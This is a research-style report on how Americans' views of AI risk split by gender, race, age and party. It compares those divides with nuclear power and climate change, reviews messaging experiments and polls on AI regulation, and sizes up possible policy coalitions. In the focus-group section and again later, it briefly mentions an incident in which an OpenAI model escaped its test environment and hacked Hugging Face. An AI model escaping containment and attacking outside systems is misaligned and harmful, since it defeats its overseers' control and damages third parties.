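| People of colour and white people | +9 | −4 | Black +8, Hispanic +1 | Black −8, Hispanic −7 |
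| Youngest and oldest | −12 | +5 | −5 | +13 |
| Democrats and Republicans | +14 | +12 | +38 | +5 |
| Egalitarians and hierarchists | Plus, clear | No data | Plus, clear | Weak, minus in 2021 |

The comparison is imperfect. People can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without thinking AI is dangerous. The climate question has a 50-year horizon and the AI question a 20-year one, and only the AI question includes the option "equally positive and negative". Gallup's youngest group is 18 to 34 and its oldest is 55 and over, while the other two columns compare people under 30 with those 65 and over. The worldview entries for nuclear power and climate cannot be separated, because both come from a single score that Kahan's group built in 2004 from questions on pollution, global warming and nuclear plants.

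Many of the smaller gaps could also be due to chance. In the Gallup and YouGov samples, the margin of error is about 8 points for a gap between women and men, 10 to 12 for a gap between parties or age groups, and about 13 for YouGov's gap between Black and white respondents. Pew's AI sample is much larger, and its gender, race and age gaps all exceed their margins of error.

### What AI resembles

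The gender gap on AI runs in the same direction as the gaps on nuclear power and climate change, but it is closer in size to the one on climate change. It is 7 to 14 points, depending on the question, compared with 9 to 12 on climate change and about 30 on nuclear power. The gap may be smaller than on nuclear power partly because "a nuclear plant" brings a particular accident to mind, while "AI" covers everything from spam filters to machines that no one controls.

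Women expect more harm than men do from both AI and climate change, but they are not clearly more likely to expect either to end humanity. In YouGov's June survey, 27% of women and 25% of men thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction, though 34% of men and only 20% of women said this was "not at all likely". AIPI found no gender gap in agreement when it asked about losing control of AI.

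The gender gap on AI looks more like the one on nuclear power, because both gaps also appear among scientists and other experts. If the parallel holds, the gap on AI will persist even when people use AI more and know more about it, as the gap on nuclear power has persisted for decades.

The racial divide on AI differs from those on nuclear power and climate change. People of colour are more opposed to a local nuclear plant, and YouGov found that Black respondents expect more harm from climate change, but white adults are the most negative about AI. Blue Rose Research (2026), which surveyed 6,594 people online in March, supports the AI finding with a different question. Among Black respondents, 47% were optimistic about the future development of AI and 33% were pessimistic, compared with 41% and 43% among white respondents without a college degree.

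The comparison by age is the least certain. Young adults are the most negative about AI in Pew's survey and in NBC's March poll. Blue Rose Research found the opposite that same month, with 47% of people aged 18 to 34 optimistic and 36% pessimistic, compared with 41% optimistic and 44% pessimistic among those 65 and over. It recruited from online panels, whose younger members may be unusually at ease with technology, and its question about "future development" may have made people think of progress more than jobs. Neither finding matches the pattern for climate change, where age hardly matters among Democrats.

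The partisan gap on AI is much closer to the gap on nuclear power than to the gap on climate change. Democrats' odds of opposing a local nuclear plant are about 1.8 times Republicans'. For AI, the ratio has been between 1.2 and 2.8 in 2026. In July, YouGov (2026) found that 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, an odds ratio of 1.7. For the belief that humans are causing global warming, the ratio in Gallup's latest poll is 23.

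Gallup's March poll also allows a closer comparison, because it asked about worry over climate change and the environmental effects of AI data centres in the same way. Among all adults, 44% worried a great deal about climate change and 46% about data centres. Among Republicans, the figures were 6% and 27%. Many Republicans who dismiss climate change accept that AI data centres are an environmental problem. Democrats were less worried about data centres (56%) than they usually are about climate change.

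The worldview divide on AI appears to differ from those on nuclear power and climate change. In 2004, egalitarians saw more danger in both than hierarchists did, but in 2021 they expected more benefit from AI than hierarchists did. The 2021 survey predates chatbots, and researchers would have to repeat it to learn whether egalitarians have since changed sides, as Democrats have.

### Is AI where climate change was in 1997?

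The partisan split over AI resembles the one over climate change in several ways. Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers about AI in 2025, as they had about global warming in 1997. In both cases a gap opened soon after a president took a side. The AI gap is now about as wide as the 2001 gap over the cause of warming, when Democrats' odds of blaming human activity were 2.4 times Republicans'. Like the fossil fuel industry, the AI industry is rich and is spending money to prevent regulation.

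Few voters have a settled opinion on AI. Jain reports that 27% of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, about the same as YouGov's figure of 26% for climate change, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People who seldom think about a subject have reason to adopt their party's view of it.

Party divides can widen quickly, as they did on renewable energy. Kennedy and Kikuchi found that 65% of Republicans in 2020 wanted the country to give wind and solar power priority over fossil fuels, but only 28% did in 2026. Democrats' support fell from 91% to 83%, so the party gap grew from 26 points to 55. The share of Republicans who think solar power is better for the environment than most other energy sources has also fallen 14 points since 2021, so their beliefs about the facts changed along with their preferences.

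The strongest reason to doubt that AI will follow the same path is that Republicans have not dismissed its dangers. The share of Republicans who blamed human activity for climate change almost halved. By contrast, conservatives' worry about AI ending humanity has hardly changed since 2023, and the gap opened because liberals' worry grew. Republicans' concern about AI in daily life did fall, but only to the Democrats' level.

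Republican leaders are also giving their voters conflicting signals on AI. Such divisions can end quickly. Republicans were divided over climate policy in 2008, as McCain's position showed, but united against it within two years. Limits on emissions threatened coal and oil jobs in Republican areas, so Republican politicians had a local reason to oppose them. But AI itself threatens jobs in Republican areas and brings data centres there. In Gallup's poll 63% of Republicans opposed a data centre near them, 20 points more than opposed a nuclear plant.

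Genetically modified food is evidence that a technology can frighten people without becoming a partisan issue. In Kahan's 2013 data, it worried even the white men who played down climate change. *The New Food Fights* (2016), a report by Pew Research Center, found that about four in ten Americans thought such food was worse for health than other food, and that Democrats and Republicans hardly differed. That year, Congress passed a law on labelling such food with votes from both parties.

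Widespread worry about a technology therefore does not split the parties by itself. Genetically modified food never became a campaign issue, no president identified himself with it, and farmers who planted it had supporters in both parties. Some of these conditions also held for AI in 2024, but most of those no longer do. Trump has taken a side, the industry funds candidates, and AI became a major issue in the November midterms.

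Nuclear power is therefore the most plausible guide to the next few years. Pew has found a party gap on it in every survey since 2016, but the gap has never come close to the one on climate change, and support rose in both parties when the reasons for building reactors became more persuasive. A similarly moderate gap fits the current AI figures better than either extreme, though the parties have disagreed in only one year of AI polling.

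Two signs would suggest that opinion on AI is dividing by party the way opinion on climate change has. One is a sustained fall in Republicans' concern, not just a rise in Democrats'. The other is a wider party gap among graduates than among people without degrees, as there is on the cause of global warming. Pollsters already record every respondent's party and education, so they could check for the second sign now.

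## What messages and messengers do to the divides

Polls show that Democrats and Republicans moved apart on AI in 2026, but they can't show what moved them. Experiments can, because researchers randomly assign people to see different messages and then compare their answers. Two of the most informative experiments on how messages divide people were about nanotechnology and a vaccine. The AI experiments are newer, and few report results by gender or party.

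### Balanced information about nanotechnology

Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, describe an experiment that Kahan, Slovic and several colleagues ran in December 2006. Nanotechnology, which uses extremely small particles to make new materials, suited the experiment because 81% of the roughly 1,850 American participants had heard little or nothing about it. About 1,500 of them gave their opinions straight away. The other 350 first read two paragraphs, one on possible benefits such as stronger products and better medical treatment, and one on possible dangers such as harm from breathing the particles.

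Reading the paragraphs barely changed overall opinion. Among people who had not read them, 53% thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 36% thought the reverse, compared with 57% and 38% among those who had. But some groups moved in opposite directions. In the next table, a higher number means a group saw more benefit relative to risk on a four-point scale.

| Group | Without the information | With the information |
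|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchists | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |
| Men | 2.81 | 2.91 |
| Women | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| White participants | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Black participants | 2.32 | 2.02 |

People with different worldviews had nearly the same opinions before they read anything. Afterwards, individualists and hierarchists were more favourable than communitarians and egalitarians, as they usually are about industrial hazards. Liberals were more favourable than conservatives before reading and less favourable afterwards. Kahan's group attributed this to biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that suits their leanings and discount the rest.

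The shifts were small. The largest worldview shift, between individualists and communitarians, was 0.27 points on the four-point scale. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the expected direction and so reach significance more easily. The hierarchy result would have failed the usual two-tailed test. The gap between white and Black participants grew more than any worldview gap, but if Black participants were a tenth of the group that read the paragraphs, as they were of the whole sample, that group included only about 35 of them. The widening of the gap between men and women could have been due to chance.

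The experiment also bears on whether familiarity makes people less afraid. Among people who already knew a lot about nanotechnology, 83% saw more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of those who knew little or nothing. Yet the new information did not make people more favourable on average. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who are inclined to like a technology are more likely to learn about it. However, participants read only two paragraphs, which is a weak test of what months of experience with a technology would do.

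A later experiment in the series kept the information about nanotechnology the same but emphasised different uses. Emphasising consumer goods led individualists to see more benefit and egalitarians and communitarians to see more risk. Emphasising pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. Emphasising protection against arsenic in drinking water or attacks with biological weapons made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier, apparently because alarm about one danger spread to the other. If people respond to AI the same way, advertising it as a defence against foreign weapons might make them think AI itself is riskier.

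### An advocate's values

In 2007 the same research group studied the effect of who delivers a message, using the dispute over whether American schoolgirls should have to be vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, divided 1,538 adults into three groups. One group of 254 gave their opinions without reading any arguments, and another of 252 first read one argument for compulsory vaccination and one against. The other 1,032 read the same two arguments beneath photographs of fictional professors, whose book titles signalled their worldviews. *The War on American Manhood*, for example, identified a hierarchist. The researchers matched professors with arguments at random.

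The next table gives perceived vaccine risk, on a four-point scale, for the two types of people the researchers expected to differ most. The figures are model predictions for a typical member of each type, not averages of actual participants.

| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no named source | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
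| Each type's like-minded professor argues the side it leans towards | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The professors swap sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Both professors equally close to the participant's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

To estimate the effect of the professors, Kahan's group placed participants and professors on a map with hierarchy on one axis and individualism on the other. They then calculated

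affinity = distance to the professor for vaccination − distance to the professor against it

A higher affinity score means the participant's values are closer to the opponent's. Perceived risk rose by 0.19 points for each extra point of affinity, after the researchers controlled for the participant's own worldview. Swapping the professors therefore reduced the gap by 0.67 points, with a margin of error of about 0.47. The effect is clear, but its size is uncertain, and the model explained only 7% of the differences between participants.

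When the professors were equally distant from a participant, the gap was 0.50, hardly smaller than the 0.57 when no names were attached. So a mixed set of advocates may keep a divide from growing but not close it. The comparison between the two gaps is rough because the researchers surveyed the two groups four months apart.

Kahan and colleagues advised against recruiting unexpected advocates, because people may suspect manipulation. In 2007 Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, ordered compulsory HPV vaccination. After it emerged that the vaccine's manufacturer, Merck, had contributed to his re-election campaign, the state legislature overturned the order. A politician who takes money from AI companies and then vouches for their products could face similar suspicion.

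These are single experiments, and the theory behind them has had mixed results elsewhere. *Truth over identity?* (2022), a study of climate beliefs, found that cultural cognition replicated only weakly across 23 countries. It used survey data, so it does not repeat either experiment.

### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments on AI warnings tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people recruited online, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had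 ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone.

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce worry about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the third experiment.

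The article reports no results by gender or party. The samples were balanced by gender and ideology, and the researchers have published their data, so others may be able to check whether the headlines affected Democrats more than Republicans.

### Jobs, children and weapons

Campaigners often prefer to talk about more familiar harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, while those about human extinction did worst.

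Some of the differences between groups match the earlier polls. Women favoured messages about children more than other people did. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality. Extinction was the worst or second-worst of the six themes for most groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

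The researchers, who want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, concluded that extinction is an ineffective theme, but their method can't support that. It forces people to rank messages against one another, which doesn't measure how many people each message persuades, and even the one ranked last may persuade many. Each theme also had only three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

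Jobs may also be a weaker theme than the ranking suggests. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw protecting them as a political issue. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Reassuring messages also change opinions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effect on the environment. Positive information made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. In Annenberg's surveys, the environment was the AI topic on which Democrats and Republicans differed most, so a message that reassured one party more than the other could change that gap considerably.

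### Technology executives and a real break-in

Tests of named people who warn about AI are scarcer. The polling firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. Participants turned dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a client, give the number of participants or explain how the firm recruited them. It contains no percentages, so the size of any effect is unknown.

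In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that the revised script worked with men and women of both ideologies.

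Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so its results don't establish that conservatives are persuaded by events but not by executives. It replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Without random assignment, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the Hugging Face story. The firm also used the story only after setting out everyday problems such as job losses and harm to children, so the results don't show whether the story would work alone.

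The July result doesn't fit a simple version of the vaccine findings. According to Axios, OpenAI has a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats, so if people mainly trusted messengers on their own side, Altman's warning should have counted for more with conservatives. Perhaps conservatives doubted that executives would keep building products they believed were so dangerous. Or they may have liked the companies because they expected them to succeed.

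Conservatives in the focus groups worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of AI chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore limits America imposed on itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Messages about China can therefore be used to argue for restrictions as well as against them.

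### The Pope, a senator and a candidate's party

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. They showed voters statements about AI by five prominent people without naming the speakers. About 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must develop moral judgement as part of their work, and 44% agreed with Senator Hawley's attack on AI as an enemy of working people. For Altman's prediction of faster scientific progress, 38% agreed, and 35% agreed with a call by David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, to remove red tape. Only 32% agreed with Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed.

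Because the names were hidden, these figures measure the appeal of the words. The Pope's statement asks for care and reverence for life, which few people would reject, while Hawley's makes an accusation. To find out whether a religious leader changes minds, researchers would have to show the same statement to some people with the Pope's name and to others without it. No such experiment on AI appears to have been published.

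In a randomised experiment, Toscano and Stone told each voter that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Candidates who supported making AI companies liable for harm to children attracted both Trump and Harris voters. In strongly Republican states, Republican candidates who backed a federal law limiting state regulation of AI lost support among voters of both parties. But in Democratic states, Republican voters favoured Republican candidates who backed such a law.

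The experiment had 36 combinations of three positions, two candidate parties, two groups of voters and three groups of states. If respondents were spread evenly, each combination had about 170 people, too few to measure modest differences reliably. The institute has also campaigned against limiting state regulation.

The experiment tested whether a candidate's position on AI changes what voters think of the candidate. It did not test whether political leaders' positions change voters' own views on AI. To test that, researchers would have to tell some voters, but not others, that Trump or a leading Democrat supports a particular rule, and then ask both groups for their views on the rule.

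### Do white male technologists put other people off?

Women's answers to general questions give little sign that they think the danger of AI doesn't concern them. A common worry is that women and people of colour do think this, because the best-known people warning about AI are mostly white men who work in technology. But *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* found that being a woman was the only trait consistently linked to greater concern about AI, opposition to its development and the belief that its risks outweigh its benefits. Being white, a Republican or a Democrat was linked to none of them.

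But women might have been even more worried if the warnings had come from other people. The gap between women and men nearly vanished in AIPI's question about losing control of AI, the danger that the men giving these warnings emphasise most. The messengers could be the reason, but so could the question's one-sided wording. The messengers could also explain why white Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people of colour, but the same gap appears on jobs, a subject that many other people talk about.

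The Engagious focus groups are weak evidence against the claim. Musk, Altman and Amodei are all white men, and their warnings divided participants by ideology, with no reported difference between women and men. Extinction messages also ranked low with most groups in Trippenbach's test, so they aren't weak only with women.

A direct test would attribute the same warning to speakers of different sexes and races. The vaccine experiment is a useful model, but all its fictional professors were white men because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of values. A new version would also need a large sample. Suppose a female speaker, compared with a male one, raised concern by 5 points more among women than among men. To detect that difference four times out of five, researchers would need about

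4 × (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 12,500 people

That is more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments. A 10-point difference would need only about 3,100.

Messengers might also affect who joins a campaign without affecting who worries about AI. A woman who fears AI may not join an organisation where nobody resembles her. Polls that measure only concern would not show this effect.

### From worry to action

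The July focus groups again suggest that support for rules on AI depends little on fear. Whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, participants supported six policies, including government testing, a switch for turning AI off in a crisis and stronger limits on exporting chips. In August, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred particular measures to the idea of "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. A message could therefore raise concern without adding much support for policies that most people already back.

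Action is harder to measure. Trippenbach's respondents chose the messages they thought would make them sign a petition or contact a representative, but people are poor judges of what will make them act. Toscano and Stone advise taking voters' reports that they would change their vote "with a grain of salt". Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports only the effects on beliefs.

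Two registered experiments come closer. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which was due to run from August to November 2026, prompts some people to think about AI in terms of their economic identity, then asks them to divide $100 among four organisations and say which policies they support. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* randomly assigns people to watch different videos, then measures their support for regulating AI and whether they sign up for training in new skills. Training is a way to protect oneself, though, so people who sign up may feel less need for the government to act.

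## Building coalitions for AI policy

Most Americans favour rules on AI, whether or not they fear a catastrophe. Campaigners who want to turn that support into law can organise the most alarmed people, who are increasingly Democrats, or the larger group who want rules for various reasons.

### What people support

A September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Guardrails for AI in the United States were very important to 74% and somewhat important to another 17%. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% of the same respondents put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI, and 14% did the reverse. Trust in the leaders of AI companies was low, with 74% having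 little or none.

Quinnipiac also asked about the pace of development, and 30% of respondents wanted American AI companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. These groups add up to 77%, but stopping and slowing would require very different laws. CBS News reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

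The parties disagree about the pace of AI more than they used to. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By July, the gap in YouGov's polling had grown from 5 points to 12. In late September, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view, although some of the increase may come from the change of pollster. Yet Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were about equally likely to give high priority to human control of AI, protecting workers and promoting innovation.

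Most Republicans also want more AI regulation. In early spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of adults, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

AIPI's June poll gives the most detailed results by party and gender, and most of its questions included an argument from each side.

| Support for each policy (%) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Men | Women |
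|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails rather than no regulation | 82 | 74 | 77 | 80 | 76 |
| Safety tests before release | 72 | 69 | 72 | 73 | 70 |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71 | 67 |
| A formal government safety review | 64 | 65 | 66 | 69 | 61 |
| Export controls on AI for China, Russia and other adversaries | 61 | 59 | 72 | 70 | 59 |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55 | 60 | 49 | 62 | 48 |
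| A temporary ban on more powerful AI rather than no regulation | 73 | 60 | 56 | 58 | 68 |
| The same ban rather than guardrails | 26 | 19 | 18 | 21 | 21 |

The margin of error is about 10 points for a gap between the parties and 8 for a gap between men and women. In the first four rows, the parties differ by at most 5 points. Democrats are clearly more supportive than Republicans only of a ban when the alternative is no regulation.

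Women worry more about AI than men, but in this poll they were no more likely to support most of the rules, partly because more of them were unsure. On the formal safety review, 20% of women and 10% of men gave no opinion, and among the rest 77% of each were in favour. Women's greater worry does show in the choice between a ban and no regulation. Among those with an opinion, 87% of women and 69% of men chose the ban. But men were more likely to favour international standards, even when the unsure are left out.

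Some groups that campaigners might count on were less supportive. AIPI found that 50% of Black voters, who vote overwhelmingly Democratic, backed the formal review, compared with 70% of white voters. Black voters were also evenly split on whether the government (41%) or the companies (40%) should lead on safety standards, while white voters preferred the government by 67% to 20%. Voters aged 18 to 34 were the least supportive age group, with 44% backing the review, compared with 74% of those 65 and over. The age result needs checking, because young people in AIPI's sample were also much less concerned about AI than older people, while Pew's larger random sample shows the opposite. Young volunteers on online panels may be unusual, or may answer less carefully.

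### Where agreement ends

A ban on building more powerful AI is popular only when the alternative is to do nothing. When the alternative is guardrails, Democrats prefer guardrails to a ban by 64% to 26%, and Republicans by 69% to 18%. The disagreement over a ban is therefore within each party rather than between them.

Voters' views are less clear on whether Washington or the states should regulate AI. Half of AIPI's respondents thought states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% would let states set their own rules without that condition, and 16% would not let them regulate it at all. Similar shares of Democrats (73%) and Republicans (67%) would allow state rules at least for now. Annenberg found that 52% of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead, and Balara (2025) reports that voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll were divided about who should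 regulate AI.

These answers are consistent if people want national rules but want to keep state rules until then. The answers don't settle the central question of what kind of federal law people want, since one could be strong or could exist mainly to cancel state laws. The half who would accept state rules "until Congress passes federal legislation" might split over a weak federal law.

The parties disagree about competition with China and cooperation with other countries. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it highly important to compete with countries like China and to grow the economy, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm. In a May poll of registered voters by Fox News (2026), about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about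 the same share of Republicans wanted it to act independently. In the December poll, women, Democrats and voters under 30 were more likely than others to favour careful development over racing ahead of China, but a majority of every group favoured it, as did eight in ten overall.

The party gap is 6 points in AIPI's poll on shared international standards, much smaller than the gap of about 20 points in Fox's poll on coordination. Fox offered the attractive alternative of acting independently, while AIPI asked only whether people supported or opposed working with others. Republicans are also the strongest supporters of export controls. They seem to support restricting exports because they fear foreign AI, but to distrust foreign governments too much to write rules with them.

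### Counting the alarmed and the supporters

People who are alarmed about AI and people who support regulating it make up two different coalitions, and simple arithmetic shows how different. Suppose that Democrats, independents and Republicans are each a third of the public, which is close to AIPI's weighted sample. If D, I and R are the percentages of each group who give some answer, then

share of the public = (D + I + R) / 3

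Republican part of the coalition = R / (D + I + R)

In September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that AI's risks were very serious. If the three groups are equal in size, 42% of the public holds this view ((53 + 45 + 29) / 3), and Republicans make up 23% of those who do (29 / 127). The next table shows the same calculation for three of AIPI's questions.

| Coalition | Share of the public (%) | From Democrats (%) | From independents (%) | From Republicans (%) |
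|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call AI's risks very serious (YouGov) | 42 | 42 | 35 | 23 |
| Prefer a ban to guardrails (AIPI) | 21 | 41 | 30 | 29 |
| Prefer a ban to no regulation (AIPI) | 63 | 39 | 32 | 30 |
| Prefer guardrails to no regulation (AIPI) | 78 | 35 | 32 | 33 |

People who are alarmed about advanced AI are not a majority of the public, and fewer than a quarter of them are Republicans. More than three quarters of the public supports guardrails on AI, and these supporters are split almost equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

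Many supporters of guardrails can't be alarmed about AI, because supporters outnumber alarmed people. Among Republicans, 77% support guardrails and 29% think AI's risks are very serious, so at least 48% (77 − 29) support guardrails without being alarmed. That is at least six in ten Republican supporters. Across all three groups, the minimum is 35% of the public, or nearly half of all supporters. The true figures are higher if some alarmed people oppose guardrails or are unsure about them.

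The calculation is approximate because the two polls sampled different people three months apart, and worry rose in between. But the polls would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion for Republicans. A campaign that asks Republicans to share its fear before they join will lose most of those who already agree with its policy.

### Why agreement counts for little

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, and the salience of AI has lagged far behind concern about it. In The Argument's poll of late May and early June, 27% of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, and 6% ranked it among their top two issues. The two groups were mostly different people. Jain reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both, or some 60 of the 3,008 people interviewed.

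So most of the 6% who ranked AI in their top two issues had some reason other than extinction, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely ranked two other issues above AI. The limit of two is strict, since someone who puts AI third, behind prices and health care, counts the same as someone who never thinks about it. But most races have only two serious candidates, and the issues at the top of voters' lists are the most likely to decide their choice.

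Low salience can stall a policy that most voters support. In 2025, Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI company employees who report safety risks. AIPI found that 70% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported it, yet Congress was still considering it a year later. A legislator who ignores such a bill loses almost no votes, while the companies it would affect have a strong incentive to notice who supported it.

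Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that a crisis could then move opinion quickly. Their evidence is that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. They compare AI with abortion, where polls before 2022 did not predict how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans. The comparison is imperfect because abortion-rights groups had spent decades building organisations that could respond at once, while campaigns for AI safety are much younger.

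AI may have become a higher priority for the public since that poll, which was taken before the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July and the warnings that followed in September. In NBC's November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. That figure is not comparable with the 6%, because voters did not have to rank AI against other issues, and because the question also covered data centres, which raise worries about electricity bills and building sites.

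### The vote against blocking state laws

The widest political alliance on AI to date formed in 2025 to defeat a provision in President Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans in Congress had added the provision, which would have prevented states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate version, which Ted Cruz of Texas championed, tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

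Opponents of the provision had different reasons. Democrats and consumer groups wanted to keep state protections against discrimination and fraud. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing power to Washington, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep enforcing their states' laws. Child safety groups feared losing state limits on chatbots and social media. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against copying musicians' voices. She had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, then abandoned it and led the effort to strike the whole provision.

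The margin overstates how much the senators agreed. Once Blackburn withdrew, the provision could not win a majority, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Members of the alliance also didn't have to say which state laws they thought were good. A Democrat could vote to save Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms and a Republican could vote to save Tennessee's protection for singers, even if neither would have voted for the other's law.

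The alliance has nevertheless held in Congress, where a second attempt to override state laws, in the annual defence bill at the end of 2025, also failed. Trump then signed an executive order in December, which needed no vote in Congress, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. People with different motives can keep defeating bills they all dislike, but to write a federal law replacing the state ones, they would have to agree on its contents.

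### Statements and a bill on superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. The signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

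Hinton and Bengio have warned for years that people could lose control of superintelligent AI. Bannon attacks the technology companies as an unaccountable elite, and religious signatories were more concerned with human dignity. All of them can support a statement that names no regulator or penalty. To enforce it, governments would have to define superintelligence, inspect the companies and persuade China to do the same. Nationalists such as Bannon distrust the international bodies that might persuade China.

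In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. But a majority expected companies to build superhuman AI, and people who think something is inevitable have little reason to campaign against it.

In early 2026 the institute backed a longer set of principles that covered much more than superintelligence and drew support from labour and religious organisations. They aimed to keep humans in charge of AI, prevent monopolies, protect children and human relationships, preserve freedom and privacy, and make companies responsible for harm. In a February FLI poll, likely voters chose the principles as a whole over an argument for faster development with fewer rules by 80% to 10%. Human control was the most popular of the five themes,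 at 77% to 11%, and preventing monopolies the least, at 69% to 16%.

The principles also included a prohibition on superintelligence, which had less enthusiastic support than the items around it. Of those polled, 69% agreed with it (45% strongly) and 24% were not sure, while 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down (69% strongly). Adding children, jobs and privacy therefore gave people more reasons to join than the prohibition alone. It also gave potential allies more to object to, since a conservative who worries about chatbots and children may dislike breaking up large companies. The poll can't show how many would leave over one item, because its statements were broad and few people would choose the alternative as it was worded.

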